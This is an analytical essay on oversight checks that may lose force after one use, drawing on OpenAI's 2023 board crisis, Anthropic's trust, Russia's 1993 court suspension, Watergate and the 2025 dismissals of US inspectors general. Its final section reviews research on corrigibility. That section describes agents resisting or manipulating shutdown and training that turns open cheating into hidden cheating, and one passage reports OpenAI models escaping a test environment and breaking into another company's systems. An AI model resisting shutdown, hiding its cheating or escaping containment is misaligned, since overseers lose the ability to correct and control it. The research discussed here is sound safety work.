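| The power was single-use | it restrained Altman before the dismissal, and the new directors would not use it on the same facts | the former directors say he resisted oversight; the new board backed him |
| The board spent it badly | staff and Microsoft would have accepted a dismissal with clear reasons and a willing successor | Murati, Shear and Microsoft all asked the board to explain itself |
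| It never existed in practice | staff would have followed Altman whatever reasons the board gave | Murati wanted him to stay despite her own complaints |

Poor preparation made things worse, since even people with doubts about Altman could not get an explanation from the board. But nothing in the testimony shows that a better-prepared dismissal would have lasted. The best evidence would be messages from November 2023 in which employees or investors said what would have changed their minds, or a similar dismissal by a board that had prepared its case at another company where staff could leave as easily.

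Altman's earlier conduct is weak evidence of whether the board's power to dismiss him was a check that could be used only once or one that had no force at all. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about plans to release ChatGPT without informing it. The power to dismiss him did not secure the board's involvement then, but we would expect that in either case.

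The new directors knew what the review had found when they expressed full confidence in Altman, so they would evidently not have dismissed him on those facts. This could mean that the board's power to dismiss him lost its force once it had been used, or that the new directors thought their predecessors had made a mistake.

Many of the complaints became public at the 2026 trial, and Altman kept his job. That is weak evidence that a public case would have failed in 2023, because by the time of the trial the events were more than two years old and OpenAI was worth $852 billion.

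### The checks OpenAI has now

OpenAI later proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped the idea after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. These rights come from a special class of shares that only the foundation's own board can decide to give up. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could sell its 26% stake in the business and still control the corporation's board.

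The foundation in principle provides a second line of oversight, because it can replace a corporate board that protects a bad chief executive. But the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026, counts nine of the foundation's eleven directors on the corporation's board too, so most of them would have to overrule a board they belong to.

Two of the foundation's eleven directors serve only the nonprofit. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety and security committee. The other is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the foundation appointed on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before its deadline for adding a second such director. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Christiano also attends the corporation's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The two men have too few votes to dismiss anyone, but both can hear what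 the corporation's directors hear without owing that board any loyalty.

The safety committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power is narrower than dismissal and may be easier to use. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must also consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, under terms repeated in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

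Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a release delay twice and had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring. So this check still worked after being used, which the power to dismiss arguably did not. But two uses are a small sample, since a check with only an even chance of surviving each use would survive both a quarter of the time. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed or what the delays cost, so the stakes may have been low. The committee may meet more resistance if it blocks a flagship product.

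The committee also has to know when to act. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had taken a week to realize that its models were responsible. Not For Private Gain notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about earlier warning signs, and finds no public evidence that its part-time members have their own staff for overseeing the company. Kolter is entitled to any information the corporation's directors receive, but that doesn't help if the directors aren't told.

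If the committee blocked an important release, a majority of the foundation's board could probably narrow its authority afterwards. The agreement requires advance notice to California's attorney general of any material change to that authority, which implies that the board can make one. The foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to any change that would end its right to appoint the corporation's directors. The attorney general would then have time to go to court. Nobody outside the company had such a warning in November 2023. Neither side can end the agreement alone, but it does nothing about the pressure that reversed the dismissal, because it can't stop staff from leaving.

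### Anthropic's trust

Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, which became a listed company in November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally has the authority to elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The company intends the trustees to be independent and to have no financial interest in it.

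Anthropic's trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's summary of the prospectus, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Trustees who wanted a new chief executive would have to persuade the four directors they elect, or replace them with people who agreed. The trustees also elect their own successors, so managers cannot openly replace them as they might replace an auditor. However, the founders helped select the first trustees.

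A vacancy can weaken the trust even if no one is trying to. In early October 2026, one of its four board seats was empty (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The trust's directors held three of the six filled seats, and the rules at the time let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He would presumably have one in a vote on his own dismissal, but not in a vote on whether to release a model.

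The founders have a separate source of control through a company they own together. It holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The share lapses once the company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If the board dismissed one founder as chief executive, the other six would be enough to keep the share in force.

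This share does not let the founders remove the trust's directors, so after a contested dismissal they would need to change the trust itself. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a "failsafe" that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to grow over time.

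Those rules predate the listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of stock that carries votes only on certain matters. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very hard to change because several parties must agree. Both can be right, because requiring several parties to agree gives little protection when those parties already agree.

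At OpenAI in 2023, much of the staff wanted the chief executive back. If Anthropic's employees and founders reacted the same way to a dismissal, on Mowshowitz's reading they could overrule the trust by voting, without having to threaten to leave. The trust would be less likely to be overruled if the founders or employees were divided, for instance because the chief executive had lost his colleagues' confidence too.

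| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the company's directors | the foundation's board, for every seat | the trust, for four of seven seats |
| Who could formally weaken the check after its first use | a majority of the foundation's board, after notice to California | the founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Who could make the overseers back down without changing any rule | staff and investors who threaten to leave | staff and investors who threaten to leave |

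Neither company appears to have had a contested dismissal of its chief executive under its present arrangements. If one happened, the directors' legal right to act would probably matter less in the first few days than having a successor the staff would work for.

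## Courts, prosecutors and inspectors after they act against the executive

A constitutional court that annuls a president's decree has no police or army to enforce its ruling, so it depends on others accepting the decision. In *The Role of Constitutional Courts* (2001), Epstein, Shvetsova and Knight modelled how far such a court can rule against the executive and applied the model to Russia, where President Boris Yeltsin suspended the Constitutional Court in October 1993.

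### What politicians will put up with

In the model, a president and a parliament each have a preferred answer to a constitutional question, such as how to divide power between them. Each also has a tolerance interval, the range of rulings it would accept without attacking the court. An attack can mean ignoring a ruling, overriding it, impeaching judges or suspending the court. Attacks also hurt the politicians who make them, so politicians put up with rulings that are only somewhat unwelcome.

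A politician's tolerance interval is longer when the case matters less to them, when the judges can agree on clear rulings in that area of law, when the ruling is close to what the public wants, and when the public has more confidence in the court.

As an invented example, picture a line from 0, where parliament holds all the power, to 100, where the president does. Parliament prefers 20, the president prefers 80 and the court prefers 40. The table shows what the court can safely do if both politicians tolerate rulings up to a given distance from their own position:

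| Distance tolerated | Parliament accepts | President accepts | Both accept | Court's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 to 35 | 65 to 95 | nothing | avoid the case |
| 35 | 0 to 55 | 45 to 100 | 45 to 55 | rule at 45 |
| 45 | 0 to 65 | 35 to 100 | 35 to 65 | rule at 40 |

If the politicians tolerate rulings only within 15 points of their own positions, every ruling provokes at least one of them, and a compromise at 50 provokes both. The court should therefore refuse to hear the case. If they tolerate a distance of 35, the court can rule safely, but it has to move 5 points away from its own view. If they tolerate 45, it can follow its own view.

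A court can lengthen the intervals by ruling on safer matters. When politicians obey its rulings year after year, the public comes to trust it more, and attacking it over any question becomes more politically damaging. Repeated rulings outside the intervals shorten them. The court's survival probability, s, is therefore close to 1 for rulings that everyone will tolerate and much lower for the rest.

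This complicates the advice to save a fragile check for high stakes. Axelrod and Iliev's threshold rule treats s as fixed, but the cases that matter most to the public often matter most to the president too, and his interval is then shortest. A court's power may therefore be least likely to survive in the cases that most justify using it.

Politicians in the model are also short-sighted, because each president or parliament plays for only one period before being replaced, while the court plays for many. A president who expected to stay in office for ten years could see that safe rulings were making the court strong enough to defy him later, and would have a reason to attack it while it was weak.

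### The Russian court that Yeltsin suspended

Russia created its Constitutional Court in 1991 and gave it broad powers. Judges could serve until 65. They could hear complaints from citizens, review acts of state without waiting for a real dispute, take up the president's decisions on their own initiative, and advise on whether to impeach him. One judge later said that the drafters had collected every power they could find in other countries' courts.

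The court's first ruling, early in 1992, annulled Yeltsin's decree merging the police with the internal security forces. Yeltsin seemed puzzled that the ruling bound him, but he complied after some coaxing by the court's chairman, Valery Zorkin. Hawn and Uvarov report in *Russia's Lost Guardian* that the court heard six cases in the first half of 1992 and ruled against the officials in every one. Officials obeyed five of the six rulings.

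The exception was Tatarstan, a region that planned to ask its voters whether it was a sovereign state. In March 1992 the court ruled the question unconstitutional. The judges got parliament to back the ruling and to ask Yeltsin to enforce it, but Tatarstan held the vote anyway about a week later.

In November 1992, after 52 sessions and 62 witnesses, Russia's Constitutional Court upheld Yeltsin's ban on the Communist Party's national bodies but not on its local branches. Many observers admired the compromise at first, but it left the judges bitterly divided. Several wanted the court to withdraw from political disputes and concentrate on civil rights.

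As Yeltsin and parliament fought over their powers in 1993, Zorkin increasingly sided in public with those trying to restrain the president. Yeltsin's side began taking away privileges, including Zorkin's car and the court's security guards.

On 21 September 1993 Yeltsin dissolved parliament by decree and instructed the court not to meet. It met that day and found that the decree was grounds for removing him from office. Four judges dissented, including Tamara Morshchakova, who argued that nobody had formally asked the court to rule.

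Yeltsin defeated parliament by force in early October. On 5 October the court announced that it could no longer review official acts, because four judges who supported Yeltsin were refusing to take part in much of its work. Zorkin resigned as chairman the next day, after Yeltsin's chief of staff warned him that he might face criminal charges. On 7 October Yeltsin suspended the court.

The court's check on Yeltsin was not strictly single-use, since he had complied with earlier rulings against him. But the court had never before issued a ruling that tried to end his presidency. It lost its power as a result, and the ruling did not save parliament.

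### A second court with safer cases

Yeltsin did not dismiss the judges of Russia's Constitutional Court. A new constitution, adopted in December 1993, enlarged the court from 15 seats to 19, and a law of July 1994 narrowed its powers. The court could no longer take up cases on its own initiative, rule on whether political parties were constitutional, or advise on whether there were grounds to impeach the president. New judges would serve 12 years. The law also made it easier for citizens to bring complaints.

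The extra seats mattered because nine of the thirteen sitting judges had opposed Yeltsin in September 1993. Six new judges and the four dissenters together would have had a majority of ten to nine. Hawn and Uvarov find that the newcomers did not make the court fully loyal to Yeltsin.

The court could not sit until every one of those seats was filled, which took months because Yeltsin and the upper house of parliament could not agree on the nominees. According to Sharlet, in *Constitutional Law and Politics in Russia*, the war in Chechnya ended the disagreement, because members of parliament wanted the court to review the decrees that had sent in the army, and so the upper house quickly approved the last nominee. The court met again in March 1995, seventeen months after its suspension.

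Epstein and colleagues sorted its decisions by subject:

| Subject | Decisions, 1992–93 | Of these, with a dissent | Decisions, 1995–96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of powers | 9 (31%) | 6 | 4 (12%) |
| Federalism (central government and regions) | 9 (31%) | 5 | 6 (18%) |
| Individual rights | 11 (38%) | 2 | 24 (71%) |
| Total | 29 | 13 | 34 |

They estimate that the tolerance intervals overlapped only on individual rights in 1992–93, so 18 of the first court's 29 decisions were in areas it should have avoided. By 1995–96 the intervals also overlapped on federalism, because the new constitution had settled the main principles and Yeltsin was making deals with regional leaders. On that basis, 30 of the second court's 34 decisions were safe.

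Part of this improvement comes from reclassifying federalism as safe. But the share of decisions on individual rights, which they rated safe in both periods, rose from 38% to 71%, and a rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is harder to say why the cases changed. The 1994 law removed some political cases from the court and gave citizens easier access, which would have changed the mix of cases even if the judges had not considered their safety. Epstein and colleagues reply that the judges had plenty of choice, since they seriously considered only about 1,500 of the 40,000 petitions received after 1995. Some judges also said they were deliberately avoiding politics. In December 1995, just before an election, the court refused to hear a challenge to the rule that parties needed 5% of the vote to win seats from party lists. One judge explained that the court "should not be itching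 for a political fight". This is good evidence that caution played a part, though nobody has compared the cases the court accepted with all those it turned down.

Epstein and colleagues also warn that they placed the politicians and their tolerance intervals along the line by judgment, using speeches, interviews, press reports and histories. They could not calculate how uncertain these placements were, but they argue that the model depends only on the order of the players and whether the intervals overlapped.

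A bigger problem is that some of the evidence for the intervals comes from the conflict they are meant to explain. For instance, part of the evidence that the public was closer to Yeltsin than to the court is that the court lost. A survey from January 1993 is better evidence because it predates the suspension. It found that 10% of Russians generally trusted the court, compared with 23% for the president.

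The comparison also covers only two courts, one that took political cases and was shut down, and one that mostly avoided them and survived. The second court faced a president who had already won the struggle over the constitution, so he may have had less reason to attack any court, whatever cases it took.

For a time, the second court seemed to be gaining strength. In 1998 Yeltsin said he had to comply with a ruling he disliked because the court had spoken. The same year, the court ruled that he could not run for president again in 2000. Sharlet, looking back on the country's first post-Soviet decade, thought the court had steadily built "political and moral capital".

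Russia's Constitutional Court did not use its political capital against Boris Yeltsin's successor, Vladimir Putin. It had upheld the direct election of regional governors in 1996, but in 2005 it accepted Putin's plan to nominate them himself. In 2020 it approved constitutional changes that reset the count of his terms. The check was lost even though the court's chairman was again Valery Zorkin, who had called the emergency session against Yeltsin in 1993.

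### A prosecutor whose dismissal backfired

Twenty years before Yeltsin suspended the court, President Richard Nixon dismissed Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate, and soon faced a successor with better protection. Watergate was the 1972 burglary of the Democratic Party's offices and the White House's efforts to cover it up. Attorney General Elliot Richardson had appointed Cox in May 1973 after promising the Senate that the prosecutor would be independent.

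Cox demanded tapes of Nixon's conversations, and on 12 October 1973 an appeals court ruled that Nixon had to hand them over. Nixon offered edited summaries instead, and Cox refused them. On 20 October Nixon ordered Richardson to dismiss Cox. Richardson resigned rather than do it, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Robert Bork, the next in line, became acting attorney general, dismissed Cox and within days abolished the special prosecutor's office.

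Hundreds of thousands of people sent telegrams of protest, and members of the House of Representatives proposed impeachment. Three days after the dismissal, Nixon's lawyer told the court that the president would hand over the tapes.

Bork, the official who had dismissed Cox, restored the office in early November and appointed Leon Jaworski, a lawyer from Texas. Jaworski received the same broad powers as Cox, including the right to go to court if the president withheld evidence. As a new protection, Nixon promised not to dismiss him without first consulting eight congressional leaders from both parties and finding a consensus in favour.

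Several things helped the investigation survive Cox's firing. Most of his staff stayed and kept their files. The grand jury hearing evidence answered to a judge, not the president. Nixon's opponents controlled Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm his next attorney general. Jaworski, Cox's successor, could therefore continue where Cox had stopped.

In 1974 the special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, demanded more of President Nixon's tapes. Nixon's lawyers argued that this was a dispute within the executive branch, which the president could settle himself. In July the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Nixon. It said that the attorney general could revoke the rule that made the prosecutor independent but had not done so, and that the rule bound the executive while it remained in force. Nixon resigned on 9 August.

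Jaworski's legal protection was therefore fairly weak, since a single order could have revoked it, as Bork had abolished the office the previous October. Nixon was probably restrained more by what had happened after Cox was fired. For Cox personally, s was 0, but the special prosecutor's power to demand evidence survived and became harder to remove. This depended on a public reaction that Nixon had evidently not expected, and on a Congress that could impeach him. A more popular president might have kept the office closed.

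### Seventeen inspectors dismissed at once

Inspectors general look for fraud, waste and misconduct inside US government agencies. Congress created most of these posts under a 1978 law, after Watergate. In 2025, a judge deciding whether President Donald Trump had lawfully dismissed eight of them began her opinion with Nixon's fall, according to Law & Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*.

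Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general in January 2025, citing "changing priorities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. They learned of it from a two-sentence email. The law lets a president remove an inspector general only after giving Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. Trump gave neither, and eight of the inspectors general sued.

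On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken the law by firing the inspectors general, but she refused to reinstate them. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her as saying that being unable to work for 30 days "is not irreparable harm", the kind of harm that would justify reinstating them. Even if she had reinstated them, Trump could have notified Congress and lawfully removed them a month later. At an earlier hearing she had raised the possibility that he would put them on leave in the meantime. The notice rule could therefore delay a determined president by a month at most, and the inspectors might not be able to work during that month.

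Mark Greenblatt, a dismissed inspector who had not joined the lawsuit, welcomed the finding that Trump had broken the law and hoped it would lead to stronger protections, according to Government Executive (2025).

Reyes left open whether the inspectors could get other remedies, such as back pay. She put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not limit him to dismissing them for cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The ruling does not necessarily settle the inspectors' case, because the law on inspectors lets a president dismiss them for any reason as long as he gives notice and explains why.

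The inspectors' lawsuit then resumed. On 20 July 2026, Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, and to schedule a conference for late August (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Storch v. Hegseth* docket). By June, Trump had dismissed nearly 20 inspectors, and his administration had withheld funding from the council that coordinates their work (Newhouse, 2026, *Who watches the watchdogs?*). In November 2026, Lerner wrote that inspectors were caught between the executive's priorities and their statutory independence, and that the debate over how to fix this was nearing a decisive point (*The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs*).

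The mass dismissal does not fit the definition of a single-use check very well. Trump removed the 17 inspectors within days of taking office, and nothing suggests that each of them had just used their powers against him. If inspectors lose their posts whether or not they act, both persistence (q) and s are low, and they gain nothing by holding back.

Trump's April 2020 removal of Michael Atkinson fits the pattern better. Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector, had told Congress about the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring presidents to give detailed reasons for removing an inspector. Trump broke this rule, among others, in 2025.

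The inspectors' offices still exist and have the same legal powers, so much depends on how their new heads use those powers. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) reports that the new inspector at the Department of Veterans Affairs had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary, whose work she now oversees. It also reports that inspectors at cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024.

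Those figures suggest weaker oversight but don't prove that the new inspectors are avoiding trouble. The same half-year included a 43-day government shutdown, and an office that has just lost its leader may work more slowly for a while. Knowing whether the published reports were less critical of senior officials would be more informative.

### What each overseer lost

| | Person | Legal power | Public support |
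|---|---|---|---|
| Russian Constitutional Court, 1993 | the chairman lost his position, but the judges kept their seats | suspended, then narrowed | low before the suspension |
| Watergate prosecutor, 1973 | dismissed | abolished, then restored within weeks with more protection | strong enough to force the president to retreat |
| US inspectors general, 2025 | 17 dismissed | unchanged on paper | not strong enough to reverse the dismissals |

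Replacing a person damages oversight least when the successor wants to continue the work and would also be hard to dismiss. Both were true of Jaworski. In 2025 the president dismissed inspectors, did not have to reinstate any of them, and chose their successors. The new inspectors therefore have reason to expect that he could dismiss them just as easily.

Court rulings on legality made little difference in either American case. In November 1973 a federal judge found that Cox's dismissal had been illegal, but Cox, who was not among the plaintiffs, did not get his post back. The pressure on Nixon to appoint a successor on stronger terms was what mattered then. The inspectors won a similar finding in 2025, but there was no such pressure in their case.

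The Russian court shows that keeping judges in office may not help if they lose their powers and have few supporters. It also shows that a court can regain some legal power and still be unwilling to use it against a president.

### The cases that nobody remembers

Cox, the Russian court and the dismissed inspectors are well known because something dramatic happened to them. When a president drops an illegal plan because the attorney general warns that a court would annul it, there is usually no public record. Histories of oversight therefore probably overrepresent overseers who lost their posts.

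A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 100 governments consider breaking the law, and the threat of a ruling stops 70 of them. The court has to act in the other 30 cases, surviving in 20 and being shut down in 10. If historians write about every shutdown but only a quarter of the survivals, they describe 10 shutdowns and 5 survivals. A reader would conclude that two thirds of courts that act are destroyed, when the true share is one third. The reader would also learn nothing about the 70 cases where the threat alone worked.

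Germany offers some evidence of those missing cases. Epstein and colleagues cite interviews by the political scientist Georg Vanberg with members of the German parliament. One told him that no deputy thought it advisable to move against the constitutional court, because anyone who did could easily get "a bloody nose". Such a threat works without leaving a ruling or a dismissal to study, and we know about this one only from Vanberg's interviews.

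Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Judges who expect to be shut down may stay silent, as the Chinese directors most at risk of removal probably did. Even a complete record of the courts that acted would then understate the danger to those that did not.

One partial remedy is to count everything an overseer did, not just its most famous act. In Russia, that means counting the five rulings that officials obeyed in the first half of 1992 as well as the court's suspension in 1993. But even a full count omits the decrees Yeltsin never issued because he expected the court to annul them.

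### Does caution save a court or make it harmless?

The case for caution is that a court needs to survive long enough to become useful. Suppose that a ruling against the president in a grave case prevents harm worth 30 if he obeys it. If he disobeys, he closes the court and its work on citizens' rights ends. That work is worth 2 a year, which comes to 18 from next year on with a discount factor of 0.9. If a new court has a 20% chance of being obeyed, ruling brings an expected gain of 6 and loss of 14.4, so it should stay out of the case. If years of safe rulings raise the chance to 70%, the expected gain is 21 and the loss 5.4, so it should rule.

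But the court's other work may also have grown more valuable in those years. If its work on rights is now worth 10 a year, the court risks losing 90, and a 30% chance of closure makes the expected loss 27. That is more than the gain of 21, so the court should stay out again. The court has more to lose the longer its caution succeeds, so it may never find a case grave enough to justify the risk.

The Russian court's record fits this worry. Its boldest ruling of the later 1990s barred Yeltsin from another term, but he had already said he would not run, so the ruling was less risky than it looked. In 1995 the court avoided some of the questions about the war in Chechnya and mostly ruled for the president on the rest. A few judges, mainly holdovers from the first court, complained that it had become too cautious. We therefore have no example of the court using the support it had built up to win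 a serious confrontation.

Bolder rulings might not have worked better. The first court defied the president in September 1993 with little public support and achieved nothing. Under Putin, a defiant court might have lost its powers again. But waiting gives a president time to appoint new judges, so a court can keep its reputation and still lose the majority that would have used it to oppose him.

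Caution probably helped the second Russian court survive the 1990s, and citizens benefited from its 24 rulings on individual rights in 1995–96, which a closed court could not have issued. There is much less evidence that caution preserved any power to stop a president.

Under the model, a court with no safe ruling available should refuse the case, which leaves the question open for later judges. In 2005 and 2020 the Russian court instead ruled in the president's favour. This gave his new powers legal backing that any court willing to limit them would first have to overturn.

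## AI systems that learn from being corrected

Yeltsin and Nixon fought the checks on their power by attacking the people who had used those checks. An AI system usually has no power over its developer's staff, but a correction can still change how it responds to the next attempt to correct it. A capable system may also anticipate correction before it has experienced any.

### Training, memory and anticipation

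In training, a developer scores a system's behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can weaken a check even if the system has no goal that correction would interfere with. Suppose that in 100 runs of a task a system is honest in 60, cheats openly in 30 and cheats invisibly in 10. Training then eliminates the open cheating and leaves the other two behaviours in the same proportion to each other. The system now cheats in about 14% of runs instead of 40%, which is an improvement. But the overseer used to detect three quarters of the cheating and now detects none of it.

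A system can also learn about corrections without any change to its parameters, for example by keeping notes between tasks or reading a public report of how a developer caught another model. This can improve its conduct. An agent with a note that a user objected to deleted files may be more careful the next time. The same information gives the agent a reason to resist correction only if it has a goal that correction would frustrate, which could be an ordinary goal such as finishing a task.

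An AI system that has never been corrected can still resist correction, but only if it has a goal that it expects correction to interfere with. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *Corrigibility* (2015) that an agent with almost any goal can usually pursue it more successfully if it stays switched on and the goal is not changed. An agent that reasoned this way would resist the first correction as readily as the tenth, so the developer's check would not work even once.

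### Designing an agent that accepts correction

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

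Researchers have studied a small part of this problem, an agent with a shutdown button. A simple approach is to reward the agent for its task if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does. The reward for shutting down is hard to choose. In an invented example, the task is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can change that chance to 10% or 90%, but doing so reduces the value of the task to 9.

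| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent tries to keep the shutdown button from being pressed. If the reward is too high, the agent tries to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm its programmers. In this example, it does neither if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. The less the agent loses by interfering, the closer the reward must be to 10, the value of the task.

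A method called utility indifference keeps the two outcomes equally valuable as circumstances change. It adds a compensating amount, f, to the agent's reward after a press:

f = E[task reward | no press] − E[shutdown reward | press],

where E means the expected value. The agent then gains nothing by paying to change the chance of a press.

Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in this method. One is that the indifferent agent gains nothing by keeping the button in working order. For example, if it writes software to control heavy machinery, it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey a shutdown command. A check of this kind could therefore remain effective after repeated use but later fail because the agent didn't maintain it.

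The other fault is that the agent plans as though nobody will ever press the shutdown button. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5 on average. But suppose it can build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, and because the agent assumes the button stays unpressed, it values this plan at 10. It would therefore arrange its own shutdown whenever it had bad luck.

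Adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent would still gain from any resistance the penalties didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They concluded in 2015 that the shutdown problem was wide open. Researchers have since made progress. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) cites a framework by Nayebi that provably meets criteria for corrigibility by ranking the agent's objectives in strict order of priority.

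### Why an uncertain robot defers

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to maximize what is good for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Let U be the action's value to the human. Acting at once is worth E[U]. A perfectly rational human allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

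Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The robot's gain from letting the human decide can't be negative, because the human blocks the action if it is bad and allows it if it is good. The gain is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

For example, let a good action be worth 10 and a bad one −10. If the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being good, acting is worth 6 − 4, or 2. Waiting is worth 6, because the human prevents the bad outcome. The last column shows what happens if the human makes the wrong choice 5% of the time:

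| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

If the human never makes mistakes, the gain from waiting shrinks from 4 to 0 as the robot becomes certain, because the human has fewer mistakes left to prevent. Waiting becomes a loss when the human is fallible and the robot considers itself less likely to be wrong than the human, which in this example happens above 95% confidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

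Later work extends the result to other kinds of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

These models cover a single decision. Over many decisions, the robot would learn more about what the human wants from each press of the switch, and so would have less reason to defer. A robot that began in the top row of the table could reach the bottom row after enough corrections. The check would have lost force through use, even though the robot was trying to help throughout.

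That is harmless if the robot's confidence is justified. But suppose the robot is 99% sure that its actions are good when only 80% of them are. It will act at once, even though acting is actually worth 6 and waiting for the fallible human would be worth 7.5. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an underconfident robot is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also warn that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide what to do.

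### Interrupting the same agent many times

A robot can learn to avoid interruptions without planning to. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and takes it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, outdoor work is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the designers wanted it to put the outdoor boxes first.

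To fix this, Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary takeover of the robot's actions, not as part of its task. They call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Whether an agent does this depends on how it learns.

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q of how much reward each action leads to in each situation. After earning a reward r, the agent updates its estimate for the action it took:

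new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (r + δ × the highest Q in the next situation).

Here α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor. A similar method called Sarsa replaces the highest Q in the next situation with the Q of the action the agent takes there. An interruption that forces that action therefore affects what the agent learns.

Suppose the robot handles one box, δ is 0.9 and interruptions stop half of its trips. Going outside earns nothing in itself, but the next step earns 1 if the robot carries a box and 0 if it is forced to return. Q-learning uses the better of these two outcomes and values going outside at 0.9, which is more than the 0.6 for sorting. Sarsa averages over what happens and values going outside at 0.45, so the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the limit and that standard Sarsa is not.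 A small change fixes Sarsa, which is to have it update after an interruption using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the human imposed.

The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. This makes the agent less safe, because an order to interrupt it must sometimes fail, though less and less often. Under one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, an order works 78% of the time after 100 steps and 93% after a million. The proof also assumes that the agent can always get from any situation to any other, which rules out permanent damage such as destroying the button. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result without that assumption, but for an idealized agent that no computer could run.

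They could not say whether all learning methods can easily be made safe in this way, and gave the example of policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly. Developers commonly train language models with methods of that family, so the result for Q-learning does not automatically apply to language models.

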